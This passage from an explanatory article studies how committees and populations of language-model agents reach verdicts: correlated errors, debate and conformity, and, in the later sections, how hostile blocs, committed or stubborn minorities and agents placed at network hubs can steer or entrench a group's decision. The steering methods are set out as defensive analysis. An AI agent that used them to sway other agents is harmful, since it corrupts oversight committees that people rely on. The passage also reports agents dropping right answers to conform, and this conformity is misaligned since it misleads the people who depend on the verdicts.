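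Errors can also spread when one model learns from another's output. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues had small models label the questions used to train larger ones. They looked at test questions that the larger model could have answered if it had trained on correct labels. The larger model got 28% of these wrong when the small model had also missed them, compared with about 3% when the small model had answered correctly. Some of this gap arises because the questions that small models miss are harder, but the result suggests that the larger models also learned some of the small models' mistakes.

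Undisclosed links of this kind may be common. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company has described a connection. None of these studies varied one cause while holding the others fixed, so nobody knows how much each cause contributes.

### What a panel is still good for

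A panel can do worse than its best member and still beat its average member. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, while their majority vote scored 72.0%. The 15 models averaged 74.6% on Colombian law, almost ten points below their majority vote. Kohli thinks this is why Pat Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of small models did well on six datasets, since they compared the panels with the average judge.

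A panel is therefore usually safer for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Finding the best model doesn't always take much data. The 305 Colombian questions were enough to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than each of the other 14 models. But the search has to be repeated for each task. In Kohli's study, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench.

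Agreement also carries some information even when errors are correlated. Kohli's judges were right on 91% of the MNLI items on which they were unanimous and on 63% of the rest, so a split vote was a stronger sign of error than a unanimous one. But unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9% of the time, and they would almost never have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimity as a potential red flag, especially in ambiguous or novel situations.

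On some tasks, consulting a second model adds almost nothing. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three rated the same stock in a calm market, all three recommendations were "buy" 97% of the time, so the models were nearly always right or wrong together. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same accuracy.

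### Do the proposed cures work?

Kohli tested the usual advice to use models from different makers by keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families in a panel of nine. These seven judges supplied 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 for an average group of seven from the panel, and they tended to fail on the same items. Choosing judges by their measured errors works better. The best group of five supplied 2.17 effective votes, practically as many as all nine, though Kohli found that group by searching the same data used to score it. Using five judges saves the cost of the other four but doesn't make the panel more independent. Halving the average φ to 0.2 would give nine judges 3.5 effective votes, but nobody has yet assembled such a panel for these tests.

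Giving some judges more weight than others helps little. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each judge's reliability from patterns of agreement, without needing correct answers. On MNLI it reduced accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. The method can misjudge reliability when errors are correlated, because judges who share a mistake appear to confirm each other. Weighting judges by their known accuracy gave 72.2%. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any of Kohli's four datasets. A third method set the weights using the correlations. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

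Changing the number of approvals required has a larger effect. In Li and Hai's tests, a threshold chosen to suit the severity of mistakes and the correlations reduced the average loss by 16% compared with simple majority, though less than a fifth of that reduction came from allowing for the correlations. Modelling the correlations was more useful for predicting how a committee would perform on new items. A model that included them accounted for 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% for one that assumed independence. A company could use such a forecast to decide whether to trust a panel.

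#### The surprisingly popular answer

Another approach is to ask each voter for an answer and a prediction of how the others will vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most others to say yes. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, and "no" wins although only a minority chose it.

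Across 490 questions put to people, this rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on questions about state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The rule depends on voters who know something the others don't and can predict that the others will miss it. If the evidence misleads everyone, it can still choose the wrong answer.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the "surprisingly popular" rule did worse than a simple majority with language models. The study estimated each model's predictions of the others' answers from how often their answers occur together, whereas Prelec and colleagues asked people for their predictions directly. The result therefore doesn't rule out a version in which models make their own predictions. The paper proposes an inverse rule instead, which uses the predictions each model would have made if it had given a different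 answer.

#### Checking the reasoning

A committee can also examine its members' arguments. Yang and colleagues' method compares lines of reasoning at the point where they diverge. Asking another model to judge the complete answers did no better on average than majority voting. They note that such a judge may prefer the answer with more supporters even when its argument is weaker. They therefore trained their judge on pairs of right and wrong arguments, chosen so the number of supporters didn't reveal which was right.

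Their method gained 4 to 6 percentage points over majority voting on competition maths, but only 1 to 2 on a broad test of knowledge. This difference makes sense because a calculation can be checked from its written steps, while a wrongly recalled fact may have no visible flaw. All the models tested were small, with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

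### An experiment from 1986

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority output. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

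Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted only programs that passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

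But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities. For instance, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

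The authors suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places. They also point out that the reason for a joint failure doesn't matter to someone who relies on the system. The same applies to Kohli's judges, where separating difficulty from other shared errors helps explain why a panel fails but doesn't make its answer correct.

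Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. The study had tested one fairly small program, and from the start Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that the method never works. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and found that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably not have prevented many of the joint failures.

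Cost also kept the method rare, since every extra version needed another team. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models can now write the extra versions cheaply. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on chance for diversity. They recommended following hardware engineers, who look for ways that all copies of a part could fail together and change the design to prevent them.

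## Does discussion before the vote help?

Discussion helps a committee when its members hold different facts or can check each other's claims. Otherwise it usually adds little to a plain vote, and it can make the verdict worse. In the standard procedure, which researchers call multi-agent debate, each agent first answers alone. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer in the last round becomes the verdict.

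Unlike counting votes, discussion can spread a fact that only one member knows and expose a mistake, such as a wrong step in a calculation. But it also removes whatever independence the members had, and with it much of the value of having several votes.

### Why talk alone may not raise accuracy

In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), five copies of a small model scored higher on average when they voted on their first answers than when they debated before voting. The study used seven tests ranging from arithmetic to medicine. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a majority vote on the first answers 76.9%, and a vote after two rounds of debate 73.8%. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.3%. Five rounds of debate did worse than two with both models.

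For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and debate comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods scored almost the same. For Llama, voting still leads by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which agents simply count opinions. Picture each agent's belief as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round it adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. Suppose the urn holds A balls, a share p of them stands for the right answer, and the agent sees m answers that are each right with probability p. The expected share of right balls after the round is

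(pA + pm) / (A + m) = p

For example, an urn might hold ten balls, six of which stand for the right answer. The agent sees five answers, of which three are right on average, so the urn then holds an average of nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. One discussion may raise the share to 73% and another may lower it to 40%, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The result holds if the agents that an agent reads favour the right answer, on average, as strongly as it does. Identical agents who all read each other meet this condition.

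Discussion can make a committee less accurate even when its members' average accuracy stays the same. If nine independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote taken before discussion is right 73% of the time. If they then talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy is still 60%, the committee is right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

The theory also suggests that discussion would work better if agents were less likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues made each Qwen agent keep its answer once it was right, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This method requires knowing the answers in advance. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the previous majority, which is feasible in practice, accuracy reached 75.2%, still below the plain vote.

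### What changes when members can check

In the urn model, an answer gains weight only from the number of agents who give it. This assumption fails when a member can check a proof, run a test or look up a fact, because a right answer then counts for more than a wrong one with equal support. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model this in *When Debate Helps* by adding extra balls for answers whose reasons are sound.

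However, checks help only if they favour the right answer more strongly than the agent already does. In the urn where nine of the 15 balls are for the right answer, that answer starts with a 60% share. Suppose checked arguments add five more balls. If four of the five are for the right answer, its share rises to 65%. If three are, it stays at 60%, and if only two are, it falls to 55%.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether real models respond to the quality of an argument. On questions where a group's first answers were a mix of right and wrong, they showed an agent either sound or faulty reasoning of the same length, with the stated answers removed. Both models, Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, leaned more towards the right answer after sound reasoning. In another test, three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. The second result is weaker evidence because three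 messages for a wrong answer might have been just as persuasive.

Discussion can rescue a right answer that only a minority held, produce a right answer that nobody had at first, or spoil a majority verdict that was already right. The net gain is the first two minus the third. In the three-model debates in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), the majority was right on 74.3% of questions, and a minority was right on another 10%. If discussion rescued half of those minority answers, it would gain five points, but it would lose them again by spoiling one in 15 of the right majority verdicts. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did only slightly better than voting because many wins and losses cancelled out.

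In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, discussion had a small positive net effect. A procedure that combined a vote with a final judge was right 76.5% of the time when it used only the first answers, and about 78.4% of the time after two or three rounds of discussion.

Training can increase the benefit. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that accuracy rises on average if agents state their confidence, give more weight to confident answers, and are right more often when confident. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to do this, and started each debate with the five most varied of ten draft answers. On school maths, plain debate scored 84.7%, a majority vote 90.8% and the new method 93.2%. On a broad test of knowledge, the new method beat the vote by only half a point.

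### Right answers lost in discussion

Without such training, discussion often leads agents to abandon right answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, in all ten possible combinations. They ran each group five times on 100 questions from each of three tests. After two rounds of debate, the majority answer had become less accurate in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on a broad test of knowledge and in four on school maths. Accuracy fell most, from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, and rose most, from 57.8% to 63.4%, in a group with one agent of each kind.

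On one question, GPT-4o-mini had to work out how much more likely a die is to land above three than to show two even numbers in a row. It correctly subtracted 25% from 50% to get 25%. After reading the other agents' answers, it put the chance of a second even number at two in six instead of three in six, as if the first roll had used up a number, and changed its answer to 33%.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Groups that start out mostly right have more right answers to lose, so some of this is expected, but that can't explain why the majority's accuracy fell. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences makes models too agreeable, though they didn't test this.

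In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with two alternatives to find out whether the other agents' arguments contribute anything. Each team had ten copies of one model, which answered three times and then voted. In the debate, every agent read the answers and reasoning of the other nine between rounds. In one alternative, each agent revised its own answer without seeing anyone else's. In the other, it read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. The tests were school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and hard questions in subjects including physics, college maths and accounting.

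| Test and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Maths, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mixed subjects, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Mixed subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
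| Mixed subjects, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Revising alone did better than debate in all six rows, including the first, where debate did much better than a single answer. The differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. Each reply was limited to 350 tokens (short pieces of text), which may explain much of Ministral's collapse in maths. In pilot runs on the mixed-subject questions, the same limit had cut off most of Ministral's replies during debate. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens as revising alone, mainly because every agent had to read the replies of nine others.

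The agents conformed heavily. On the mixed-subject questions, Qwen agents gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time, and still did so 77.2% of the time when shown two other answers instead of nine. Here, debate raised average agreement to 90%, compared with 82% when agents revised alone, but accuracy was six points lower. Following the majority can still be sensible in other cases, since it is often more reliable than one agent. The agents' stated confidence was also a poor indicator of accuracy. In the maths debates, Qwen agents reported an average confidence of 98% but were right only 56% of the time, and those that were right were barely more confident than those that were wrong.

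*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert member's performance even when they knew who the expert was, because they compromised between views instead of deferring. Larger teams did worse. Compromising also gave teams some protection against hostile members.

Most of these debates used small models, and stronger ones may be better at checking arguments. But size alone may not prevent conformity. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, agents running on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the majority 95.4% of the time.

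### When each member holds part of the evidence

The agents in these experiments all had the same question and information. Discussion should be more useful when each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists have studied this since 1985 with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone has point to a wrong choice and only the members' private facts reveal the right one. Human groups often fail these tasks. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member has.

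Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents must choose between North Hill, East Town and West City in an emergency. They all know that East Town and West City have shelter or supplies, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out East Town and West City and leave North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

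Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best group, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1%. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks, and the people's accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it. People who had all the facts reached 60.4%. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion, and reached 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion helped both people and GPT-4.1, but the groups still used only part of what their members knew between them.

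Li and colleagues then changed the procedure for GPT-4.1 on those three tasks to see where it went wrong:

| Change to the discussion | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Agents learn that their information may differ | 36.7% |
| Instructions tell agents to share everything | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents argues against the others | 49.2% |
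| Every agent's facts go to the whole group first | 96.7% |

The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them, and groups with all the facts even did better than single agents with the same facts. But the agents had trouble getting the facts into the discussion before everyone settled on an answer.

Adding more dissenters or more discussion didn't help. Accuracy fell back to 34.2% when two agents argued against the others, and results were worse after 20 rounds than after 15. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although both figures rest on only a few tasks.

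### Biases that no single agent has

Interaction can also give a group a bias that its members lack. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a naming game. In each encounter, two agents picked at random from a population of copies of one model simultaneously choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and none sees the whole population. After enough encounters, nearly all the agents usually settle on the same word. Neither word is correct, so an unbiased population would settle on each about half the time.

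The researchers measured how likely GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B were to choose each word after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate populations. They first checked that the simulations matched games the models actually played. The eleven word pairs were socially sensitive. Some populations amplified a preference that single agents already had, some reversed such a preference, and some developed a preference that single agents did not have.

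GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three that reached agreement settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

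Luck largely determines which word a small group settles on, because whichever word gets ahead early tends to win. In a large group, early luck evens out, and any slight bias in how agents respond to their memories can push every run toward the same word. Testing a single agent with an empty memory can't reveal such a bias.

The naming game has no right answer, so it can't show that interaction makes a committee less accurate. The agents also exchange words rather than arguments, though the bias still grew with group size in a version where they gave short justifications. If a hundred agents will settle a matter among themselves, Flint and colleagues' results are a good reason to test all hundred together rather than just one or three.

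### When to let members talk

Discussion is worth trying when members have different evidence, or when one of them can settle a disputed claim by running a test, checking a proof or looking up a source. Copies of one model with the same evidence have little new information to share, and having each revise its answer alone takes less compute. Early agreement is a reason to skip discussion only if all members have seen the same evidence. In a hidden-profile task, where the evidence for the right answer is split among the members, they may well all start with the same wrong answer.

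If the members do talk, they should share all their facts before anyone recommends a verdict, and record their votes before reading each other's. In the refund example, where three confident agents talk four others out of their objections, the final vote would be nine to none, but the first votes would have been five to four. That split would have given the company a reason to look more closely, and sending two refund requests at once would have settled the question.

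First votes also give the committee a verdict to fall back on. Bertalanič and Fortuna looked at 100 cases in which Ministral teams failed after debate but succeeded when the agents revised alone. In 56 of them, most of the agents had been right before the debate began. A company that records first votes can check how many past verdicts discussion corrected and how many it made wrong, and drop discussion for the kinds of case where it does more harm than good.

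An agent that has committed to an answer privately may also be more willing to defend it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) measured how often agents repeated the majority view when they could have disagreed. In its mathematical model, discussion can correct a wrong majority only if agents do this rarely enough. In its experiments, agents that kept their own answer in private corrected a wrong consensus more often. Hiding members' names might reduce conformity further, but a committee needs stronger measures against members who try to mislead the others.

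Votes cast after a discussion shouldn't count as independent evidence, however many of them agree. A company estimating how many effective votes a committee supplies should use the votes cast before discussion, because later votes mix the members' own errors with those they picked up from each other.

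## How few agents can steer a group?

Two hostile agents out of nine can make a majority vote less reliable than a single honest agent. Take the earlier committee of nine independent members, each right 70% of the time, whose majority is right 90% of the time. Suppose a bloc takes some of the seats and always votes for the wrong answer. The right answer still needs five votes, all from the remaining members. If the bloc has two seats, at least five of the seven honest members must be right, which happens 65% of the time. If it has three, at least five of the six must be right, which happens 42% of the time. These figures are the same whether the bloc's seats belong to conspirators or to copies that one owner runs under several names.

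A bloc can usually steer a group even if some of its votes are correct. Like the contractor's agents in the refund example, it can approve every change, which is the right vote whenever the change is good.

| Seats held by a bloc that always approves | Faulty changes rejected | Good changes approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| One | 81% | 94% |
| Two | 65% | 97% |
| Three | 42% | 99% |
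| Four | 17% | 99.8% |

If one change in ten is faulty, a three-seat bloc raises the share of correct decisions from 90% to 93%, but the share of faulty changes the committee accepts also rises, from 10% to 58%. A company that tracks only overall accuracy would conclude that its committee had improved.

In a very large committee, chance evens out and only the proportions matter. Let f be the share of seats held by a bloc that votes for the wrong answer. Honest members hold the other 1 − f, and a share p of them vote correctly, so the right answer wins only if

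(1 − f) × p > 1/2, which means f < 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest members are right 70% of the time, a committee's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows, provided the bloc's share stays below 28.6%. Above that limit, accuracy approaches zero. The limit is 16.7% if honest members are right 60% of the time and 44.4% if they are right 90% of the time. In a committee of nine, accuracy falls more gradually as the bloc grows, but a bloc with two seats, 22% of the total, already lowers it by 25 percentage points when honest members are right 70% of the time.

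Correlated errors make the committee less accurate to begin with, but they can also reduce the effect of a bloc. In the earlier example with evidence that misleads on a fifth of the questions, nine honest agents are right 79.5% of the time. A two-seat bloc lowers this to 72% and a three-seat bloc to 59%, both well above the figures for independent members. The bloc has less effect here because the majority has votes to spare when the evidence is good and would nearly always have been wrong anyway when the evidence misleads.

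### Agreeing without a trusted count

These calculations assume that someone honest counts the votes. If the members must rely on each other's messages instead, a hostile member can tell one colleague that it approves and another that it rejects. In computer science, a Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, and Byzantine agreement is the task of reaching a common decision despite such agents. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signatures, Byzantine agreement requires the group to have more than three times as many members as Byzantine agents.

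In a committee of three, one liar can make the two honest agents disagree. Suppose agent A announces its verdict to B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. The honest agents must end up with the same verdict, and if A is honest, it must be A's. B hears "approve" from A, but C reports that A said "reject". If C is lying, A is honest and B must approve. If instead A lied by telling them different things, B has received the same messages, so it must still approve. By the same reasoning, C, which heard "reject" from A and "approve" from B, must reject. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep its lies consistent.

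Adding a fourth member solves the problem. B, C and D pass on what A told them, and each takes the majority of the three reports it has. If A is honest, a single liar can't outvote A's own message and the one honest report. If A is the liar, the other three pass on its messages faithfully, so all three have the same reports and reach the same verdict. In general, a committee needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so a committee of nine can tolerate two. Signatures would also solve the problem for the group of three, because C couldn't forge a signed "reject" from A.

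The one-third limit concerns whether honest members agree, not whether they are right. A company that sends every vote to a trusted program does not need a protocol for reaching agreement, so only the limit on blocs applies. That limit also happens to be one third when honest members are right 75% of the time.

### One hostile agent or six?

Language models don't follow these protocols unless a program makes them. Two studies tested how well groups cope by talking instead, and their results seem to contradict each other.

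Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. In every round, the agents saw each other's proposals and reasons, and the game ended when two-thirds voted to stop. A group succeeded if all its honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. Without hostile agents, groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3 14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3 8B. An ordinary program could solve this version in one round by always choosing the lowest number. Just mentioning that hostile agents might be present lowered Qwen3 14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

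Agreement collapsed when a single hostile agent joined eight honest ones. Most failed runs reached the 50-round limit, and groups rarely settled on an invalid number. But the hostile agent was told to prevent agreement, not to promote a number of its own, so the experiment measured sabotage more than steering. The agent also had to send everyone the same message, so it couldn't use the tactic behind the one-third limit. The honest agents' instructions may have made its job easier. They stated in one place that all agents had to propose the same number, and in another that only the honest ones did. An agent that followed the first statement would have kept waiting for the hostile agent to agree.

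*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven agents withstood six malicious members, but the "malicious" agents were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with ordinary instructions to solve the problem. The seventh agent was the stronger GPT-4o-mini. The researchers picked ten school maths problems on which strong models do well and weak ones badly, and the group got nine right when every agent could hear every other. In this group, 63% of the first answers were right. Even if GPT-4o-mini was always right, the six weaker agents must have been right 57% of the time, so they were not a hostile majority.

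Zheng and colleagues' ten safety questions were a harder test, because only 27% of the first answers were acceptable. The fully connected group still got eight of the ten right. Agents arranged in a chain got two right, and a group whose members all communicated through a weaker agent got one. A lone capable agent can apparently correct well-meaning colleagues if its messages reach all of them, but it may not be able to correct colleagues that are deliberately wrong.

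### Does it help if answers can be checked?

The maths groups may have done so much better because anyone can check a sum, whereas no arbitrary number is better than another. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test this idea with agents that really were hostile. One deciding agent read a question along with five peers' answers and reasons, then gave the verdict. Every question had one right answer, and the hostile peers all argued for the same wrong one.

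Some of the questions came with a short passage about people of different races or ethnicities. The passage contained the answer in one version but not in the other, where the right answer was "unknown". The table shows how often the deciding agent was right. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers.

| Hostile peers out of five | GPT-4o, answer in passage | GPT-4o, answer unknown | o4-mini, answer in passage | o4-mini, answer unknown |
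|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Two | 97.5% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Three | 79.2% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 66.8% |
| Five | 51.6% | 23.7% | 71.7% | 27.8% |

Two hostile peers of the five did little harm, but three did a lot. Evidence in the passage partly protected both models when all five peers were hostile, but with three hostile peers it protected o4-mini and not GPT-4o. The instructions may have contributed. They told the deciding agent to base its answer on the peers' responses, which encouraged it to defer to them instead of checking the passage. They also told it not to explain its reasons, which left GPT-4o little room to work out the answer.

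Checkable answers therefore explain at most part of the difference between the two studies. More of it is probably because Berdoz and colleagues' hostile agents were trying to wreck the discussion, while Zheng and colleagues' agents only made mistakes.

### Committed minorities in large populations

When a population has settled on a common practice without a vote, an attacker can try to change it by adding a committed minority, meaning agents that keep promoting one option whatever the others do. The critical size is the smallest share of such agents that makes all the others adopt that option.

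Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured how many agents committed to an alternative it takes to change a group's convention. They used the naming game, where pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same word, and started with populations of 24 or 48 agents that had all settled on one of two letters. The share of committed agents needed to switch a population to the other letter ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B, or one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2 70B. It also depended on which letter the population had settled on, and some populations of Llama 3.1 70B dropped the less favored letter without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

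Critics object that the models may only be repeating what they learned about this game from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the tipping points match predictions from theory and human experiments. That doesn't rule out leakage, since the models could have learned the same behaviour from text about those experiments. But the size of the weakness matters more than its origin to a company whose agents can be tipped.

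#### Where the committed agents sit

In Ashery and colleagues' populations, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that could meet only their neighbours in a network. The agents followed response patterns that Flint and colleagues had measured for four models. In the most uneven network, half the agents had four or five contacts, while the best-connected agents, the hubs, had up to 100. The median critical size was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the positions with the fewest contacts.

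The critical size seems to depend on how often the other agents meet a committed one, which would explain all three figures. Each encounter uses a random link, so an agent with ten times as many contacts takes part in ten times as many encounters. The network's published statistics imply that the best-connected 3% of agents fill about 16% of the places in all encounters, and the least-connected 35% fill about 17%. In a network where contacts were more evenly spread, the median critical sizes were 6%, 13% and 15% of agents, but all three correspond to about 13% of the places. A company could estimate its exposure better from its message logs than from a list of its agents.

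The share of committed agents needed varied widely around these medians, depending on the model and the word. When any agent could meet any other, overturning the word that Llama populations favoured took a median of 24% committed agents, but overturning the other word took 0.2%, or about 20 agents in 10,000. Seven attacks from poorly connected positions would have worked only if every agent had been committed. For most models, limiting contacts to a network made the population easier to tip, so a test in which any agent can meet any other can overstate how safe a networked population is.

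#### Minorities that leave

Stubborn agents may not have to stay in a group to have a lasting effect on it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), 50 copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B repeatedly chose between two opinions while seeing all the others' choices. The researchers then added 35 stubborn agents that supported the opinion the group had rejected. The group switched to that opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. On another question, renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

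De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for the probability that an agent chooses the first option:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the first option's lead, from −1 if nobody supports it to 1 if everyone does, β is the agents' tendency to conform, and h is their own preference for the first option. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose β is 2 and everyone supports the second option. If h is 0.1, each agent has only a 3% chance of switching to the option it prefers, so the group stays where it is. If h is 0.6, the chance is 17%, and the first few to switch weaken the majority. This makes others more likely to switch, and the group returns to its preferred option.

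Of about 100 pairs of opinions, a group can get stuck on more than 60% with Gemma and 30% with the ChatGPT model tested. Thirty-five agents is not a small number compared with 50, but the result means that removing an attacker's agents may not undo the attack. A company might also have to reset the opinions of the remaining agents.

#### When stubborn agents fail to win

Stubborn agents were much less successful at steering groups on factual claims. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models change their confidence in a claim, such as that humans use only 10% of their brains, after hearing another agent's estimate. Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Up to 10% of the agents were stubborn, meaning they always reported 95% confidence. These stubborn agents moved the population's average confidence by at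 most 15 percentage points, but the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 91% to 17% with Qwen2.5 3B, and from 100% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a population instead of capturing it.

Part of this fragmentation may be an artefact of the measure, which counted a run as agreement if the standard deviation of the agents' confidence was below 0.12. If a tenth of the agents report 95% and the rest all report 50%, the standard deviation is already 0.135. The other agents may therefore have agreed among themselves in many of the runs that counted as failures.

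The finding that the stubborn agents didn't win is more solid, but it doesn't contradict the naming game results. Ten per cent is less than the median of 16% that Passaro and colleagues found for random placement, so a minority of that size would often have failed in the naming game too. The tasks also differ. In the naming game, agents earn points for matching, it makes no difference which word they choose, and they usually switch after a mismatch. When agents judge factual claims, they lose nothing by disagreeing, have some knowledge of their own, and can adjust an estimate by a few points instead of giving it up. So a small minority is probably most dangerous when agents need to agree and have little reason to prefer one option, such as when they choose a file format or a naming rule. Running both tasks with the same models would test this, but neither study did so.

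### Winning over the agent that decides

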